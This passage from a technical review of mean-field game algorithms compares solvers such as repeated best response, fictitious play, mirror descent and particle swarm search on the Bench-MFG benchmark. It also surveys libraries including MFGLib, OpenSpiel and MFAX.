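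The assumption contains most of the conclusion, so Wang also gives conditions that imply the assumption. One is a contraction condition like the one for the algorithm. Another requires the N-player worst case to move every player by the same rule, which depends only on that player's state and action and the current population. At μ, this rule must match the worst case in the mean-field equilibrium. The two-state example violates this requirement because the worst case in the equilibrium keeps agents in state 0, while the N-player worst case sends them to state 1.

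In the ring experiment, the gain from deviating shrinks as 1/√N, so with a hundred times as many players it is a tenth as large. Continuity alone would not guarantee this, because congestion gives the adversary a reason to steer other players into one player's path.

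## How the algorithms compare in tests

The convergence theorems do not apply to many games of practical interest, so choosing an algorithm depends largely on experiments. Most research groups have tested their methods on a few simple games of their own. *Bench-MFG*, by Magnino and colleagues, provides a shared test suite for stationary games, with eight algorithms, a set of hand-made games and a generator of random ones. In the main tests the algorithms know P and r exactly, so the results are little guide to how well they learn from samples.

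### Hand-made games

The hand-made games cover six classes:

- No interaction: agents on a line of seven positions earn more the further right they are, and the crowd has no effect. This is an ordinary decision problem.
- Contractive: switching between two places costs so much that everybody stays put.
- Monotone: agents on a beach want to be near a bar in the middle but dislike crowds.
- Potential: agents spread through four connected rooms on an 11 × 11 grid, with reward −α · log μ(s).
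- Cyclic: agents play rock-paper-scissors against the population.
- Population-dependent transitions: one game is the epidemic with five activity levels. In the other, agents on a grid cannot enter a cell that already holds 18% of the population.

The suite also includes the two-bar game, which has several equilibria. In the solution shown for the game with full cells, everybody stands still. Only the target cell has no penalty, and once it is full, trying to reach it takes effort and achieves nothing.

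Five of the eight algorithms are repeated best response, a damped version of it, fictitious play, online mirror descent and particle swarm search. The other three are forms of policy iteration. The basic form evaluates the current policy, switches to the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and then updates the population. The smoothed form averages the population over rounds, and the Boltzmann form chooses actions by a softmax.

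Particle swarm search treats exploitability as a function to minimise and ignores the structure of the game. It represents a policy by a list θ of scores, one for each state and action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program keeps 200 such lists, called particles, each with a velocity v. It also stores the best list p that each particle has had so far and the best list g that any particle has had. In each round, every particle moves according to

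v ← w · v + c₁ · r₁ · (p − θ) + c₂ · r₂ · (g − θ), then θ ← θ + v

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights. The method needs no contraction or monotonicity. But every move requires a new exploitability calculation, which means finding a stationary distribution and solving a decision problem.

Magnino and colleagues ran each algorithm on each hand-made game with four random seeds and reported the settings that gave the lowest average exploitability on those same seeds. Choosing settings this way favours methods with more settings to adjust. Plain repeated best response has none, mirror descent has a step size and a temperature, and the swarm has three weights and a temperature.

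Mirror descent often reached low exploitability on these games, especially the cyclic one, but only with carefully chosen settings. The cyclic game may be easier for it than it looks, because the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is an even mix of the three moves, which a softmax with a high temperature produces almost automatically. A good score on this game therefore doesn't prove that mirror descent overcame the circling described earlier.

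Fictitious play converged even in games that are not monotone, which Magnino and colleagues found surprising. The result is less surprising for the two-bar game, which has a potential, because fictitious play provably converges in related potential games. The epidemic result is harder to explain, because the suite builds the average policy with the same state-weighted formula that led to almost complete isolation and an exploitability of about 9.7 in the earlier calculation.

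The swarm beat fictitious play on several hand-made games. On the two-bar game, 50 particles were enough to reduce exploitability to about 0.00001. On the four-room game, going from 50 to 800 particles reduced it only from 0.99 to 0.64 and raised the running time on an ordinary processor from 6 to 67 seconds.

### Random games

A method can do well on a handful of games by luck, so Magnino and colleagues also generate games at random. They extend a 1995 recipe for random Markov decision processes, known as Garnets, by adding random effects of the population. They start with random transition probabilities P₀ and rewards R₀ that ignore the crowd. The crowd then enters the transitions in one of two ways:

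- Additive: P(s′ | s, a, μ) ∝ max(0, c · P₀(s′ | s, a) + ρ · X)
- Multiplicative: P(s′ | s, a, μ) ∝ P₀(s′ | s, a) · max(0, c + ρ · X)

Here X = Σ Ω(s, a, s′, y) · μ(y), summed over all states y. The coefficients Ω are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and c and ρ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Rewards have the same two forms, with a random matrix M in place of Ω. They are either c · R₀(s, a) + ρ · Σ M(s, y) · μ(y) or R₀(s, a) · (c + ρ · Σ M(s, y) · μ(y)).

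The table gives the mean final exploitability ± standard deviation over ten random games of each type. The small games have 5 states and 5 actions, and the larger ones have 25 states and 10 actions. Each heading gives the form of the transitions, then the form of the rewards.

| Method | 5 states, additive / multiplicative | 5 states, multiplicative / multiplicative | 25 states, additive / additive | 25 states, multiplicative / additive |
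|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
| Damped version | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.040 ± 0.119 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 ± 3.59 | 0.041 ± 0.124 | 0.0030 ± 0.0046 | 0.0027 ± 0.0080 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 ± 4.87 | 0.322 ± 0.967 | 0.0010 ± 0.0026 | 0.0003 ± 0.0009 |
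| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 ± 1.86 | 0.74 ± 0.85 | 0.95 ± 0.29 | 0.93 ± 0.32 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

An exploitability of 1.4 means a gain of about 0.14 per step if γ = 0.9, but only 0.014 if γ = 0.99.

On the larger games, the methods rank in almost the reverse of the order expected from theory. The simplest method, which has the weakest guarantees, comes close to an exact equilibrium, while mirror descent stays near 1.4 and the swarm near 4. In a further test with up to 400 states and 6 actions, on games with multiplicative transitions and additive rewards, repeated best response, its damped version, fictitious play and two of the three forms of policy iteration stayed below 0.001. The swarm ended at about 5.3 and took 432 seconds, compared with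 274 for fictitious play and 173 to 181 for the others. With 400 states and 6 actions, each particle is a list of 2,400 numbers, so 200 particles cover very little of the space.

### A few bad games behind the averages

In the second column, repeated best response solved nine of the ten games almost perfectly and ended at about 0.73 on the tenth. This follows from its standard deviation, which is exactly three times its mean. Three is the largest ratio possible for ten numbers that cannot be negative, and it occurs only if nine of them are zero.

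In the first column, its results are consistent with eight solved games and two with an exploitability of about 8. Other patterns are possible, but at least one game must be above 8. The swarm has the best mean in this column, and none of its games can be above 0.86. But if we leave out each method's worst game, fictitious play averages at most 0.14 and the swarm at least 0.15. The swarm leads because it has no very bad results, and it is probably no more accurate on a typical game.

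Mirror descent shows a different pattern on the larger games, where its standard deviations are small compared with its means and its error cannot have fallen below 0.1 on any of the twenty. Because the error appears in every game, unsuitable settings or runs that were too short are a more likely cause than cycling in a few difficult cases. Boltzmann policy iteration shows a similar pattern because its softmax has a fixed temperature and uses only the latest Q-values, so it always gives some probability to inferior actions.

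### Why repeated best response works so often

Theory still offers little support for the plain loop. *Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (2026) guarantees its convergence only under strong regularisation and proposes fictitious play as the alternative. The results on random games don't contradict this, because the theorems give sufficient conditions and the loop can converge in games that don't meet them.

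Repeated best response always returns a policy that takes a single action in each state. Its exploitability can be close to zero only if a policy of this kind is at least nearly an equilibrium. The larger random games must all have had such a policy. The algorithm settles when such a policy is clearly better than the alternatives, and it has trouble when agents have to randomise.

The generator also gives the population less influence in larger games. If the population is spread evenly over S states, X is an average of S independent random numbers, with a typical size of 1/√S. That is 0.45 with 5 states, 0.2 with 25 and 0.05 with 400. With multiplicative transitions, P is therefore almost independent of the population in 400-state games. With additive transitions, the many random terms scatter agents over a large part of the state space whatever they do, so changing the policy has little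 effect on μ. The 400-state test is therefore a good test of computing time but probably an easy one strategically. Repeated best response averaged 1.65 on 5-state games with additive transitions and multiplicative rewards, but stayed below 0.02 on 400-state games of the same type.

The small and larger games in the table also differ in their rewards, which are multiplicative in both types of small game and additive in both types of larger game. An additive crowd term gives the same bonus to every action in a state, but a multiplicative factor can change sign as the population shifts, turning the action with the highest immediate reward into the one with the lowest. Reversals of this kind make the loop jump.

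Some of the small games may not have an equilibrium. If every term in the transition formula is zero for some state and action, the program sends all agents who take that action in that state to the last state. With additive transitions, the chance of this for each state-action pair at a given μ is up to 3% with 5 states and below one in 30 million with 25. Near such a point, a tiny change in μ can redirect a whole group of agents, which breaks the continuity that the existence proof needs. The program also rounds transition probabilities to a finite grid, which adds smaller jumps. High exploitability on a small game could therefore be partly due to the game rather than the algorithm.

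These test results are consistent with the hardness result, which relies on finely tuned circuits. Randomly generated games are very unlikely to contain such circuits, because each transition depends on an average over all states.

### Mirror descent and its step size

In earlier tests, Perolat, Perrin and colleagues found that mirror descent outperformed fictitious play on a range of games, and they used it to solve some with hundreds of billions of states. Guo and Laurière also find that it can do very well in crowd games with a fixed number of steps, where repeated best response oscillates at high exploitability.

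In the main example, people in a concert hall move across a 15 × 15 grid for 20 steps towards two attractive spots and try to avoid crowds. After 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, mirror descent had the lowest exploitability of all the methods, at 0.0077. With noisier movement, its exploitability was 0.00075.

The next test made the penalty for crowding ten times as large. Mirror descent with the same step size remained highly exploitable. With a step size of 0.01, its exploitability was 0.66 without noise and 0.48 with noise. Fictitious play did better with noise, at 0.17, and a softmax version of it did best without noise, at 0.53.

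The left–right game shows why the step size has to shrink. Multiplying the crowding penalty by c lowers the largest step size at which the algorithm still converges from 4 to 4/c, so crowding ten times as strong needs steps a tenth as large. A user who doesn't know how strongly agents react to each other has to find the step size by trial and error.

The finite-horizon version of the epidemic is also difficult for most methods. Guo and Laurière ran several algorithms for similar amounts of time on an epidemic with two actions and 50 steps. Only minimising the *MF-OMO* objective with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, brought exploitability below 1% of its starting value. With 100 steps, two other optimisers applied to the same objective also reached that level.

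### Equal scores, different behaviour

Mirror descent and the swarm found different equilibria of the two-bar game, and a single method can also end at different equilibria depending on where it starts. Guo and Laurière measured this in a five-state game with at least three equilibria. They minimised the *MF-OMO* objective from 20 random starting points around each of the three. When the starting points were very close to the intended equilibrium, 65 to 75% of runs ended nearest to it. When they were much further away, 25 to 45% did, which is not far from a random choice among three. At every distance, at least 95% of runs reached a low exploitability, so exploitability alone would not have shown which equilibrium a run had ended near.

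*Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel et al., 2026) reports a similar case from economics. Households decide how much of their wealth to spend while shocks hit the whole economy, and they observe only wages and interest rates. The paper compares two learning methods, only one of which lets households remember past prices. The two reached similar exploitability but predicted different interest rates and wages towards the end of the 128 steps. Only households with memory increased their spending then, which pushed interest rates up and wages down.

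### Learning without a model

*Bench-MFG* includes one preliminary test of reinforcement learning. It runs fictitious play on the single-bar game with three ways of finding the best response: an exact calculation, PPO, and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). All three ended with similar exploitability, though their progress toward it and the variation between runs differed.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. The game is monotone and has seven positions and three actions, so a table with 21 entries would hold the whole Q-function. Neural networks are used mainly to generalise to states they have rarely visited, and this game does not test whether they do. Errors in a learned best response might also matter more in a game where the exact loop already has trouble.

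Wibault and colleagues compared methods that use a model of how individual agents move with methods that learn only from samples, in three games with shocks to the whole population. Over ten runs of each, the methods with a model converged about ten times faster in computing time. The populations in these games change over time, so the factor may be different for stationary games.

Even when an algorithm learns from samples, researchers need P and r to calculate its exploitability exactly. Nobody knows these functions for a real population. Researchers could estimate them from data, but errors in the estimates would then affect the result. None of the tests in *Bench-MFG* uses data from a real population. A low exploitability means that a policy is close to an equilibrium of the model, but it isn't evidence that drivers or households behave that way.

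Large stationary games are also mostly untested. The largest random games in the suite have 400 states, while a model that tracks each person's position, age and savings, with only 20 levels each, has 8,000. However, Perolat and colleagues show with huge games that size need not be an obstacle when the structure is favourable.

### Software

Magnino and colleagues have published their games and algorithms as open-source code, in a fast version for graphics processors and a simpler one in plain Python. They recommend always running repeated best response first, because if it solves a game in a few rounds, a more elaborate method adds nothing.

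*MFGLib* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python library in which users define a game by writing a reward function and a transition function. The library has five solvers, including mirror descent, fictitious play and *MF-OMO*, and a tool that automatically searches for good settings. On a version of rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of mirror descent fell noticeably faster after 50 trials with this tool. Amazon's advertising business has used the library for research and in production, but the paper gives no results from that use.

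Policies and distributions in MFGLib have a time index, so the library solves time-varying games and does not directly compute stationary equilibria. Its own random games, described in MFGLib's *API Documentation*, get transition probabilities by passing random linear functions of the population through a softmax. The probabilities are therefore smooth in μ, without the jumps found in the *Bench-MFG* generator.

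OpenSpiel is a larger collection of games and algorithms that also covers chess-like and card games. Laurière and colleagues explain that its mean-field part computes the population's distribution exactly for many games. OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* lists mirror descent, fictitious play, repeated best response and a mean-field version of PPO, and marks all of them as only lightly tested. Guo and Laurière used the library to measure how much computing time the mean-field approximation saves. On a small road network with 50 drivers, twenty updates of a solver that follows individual players took about 120 seconds, while twenty of mirror descent on the mean-field game took 0.076 seconds. They did not check whether the two solutions were equally accurate.

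The newest library is MFAX, which Wibault and colleagues released with their paper. It supports shocks that affect every agent and agents who see only part of the population's state. In a game with 100 states and 7 actions, it computed one population update in 0.0003 seconds, compared with 0.005 for OpenSpiel and 0.36 for MFGLib. It can also replace the exact update with one based on a sample of simulated agents, so researchers can test how well an algorithm performs when the population is known only approximately.
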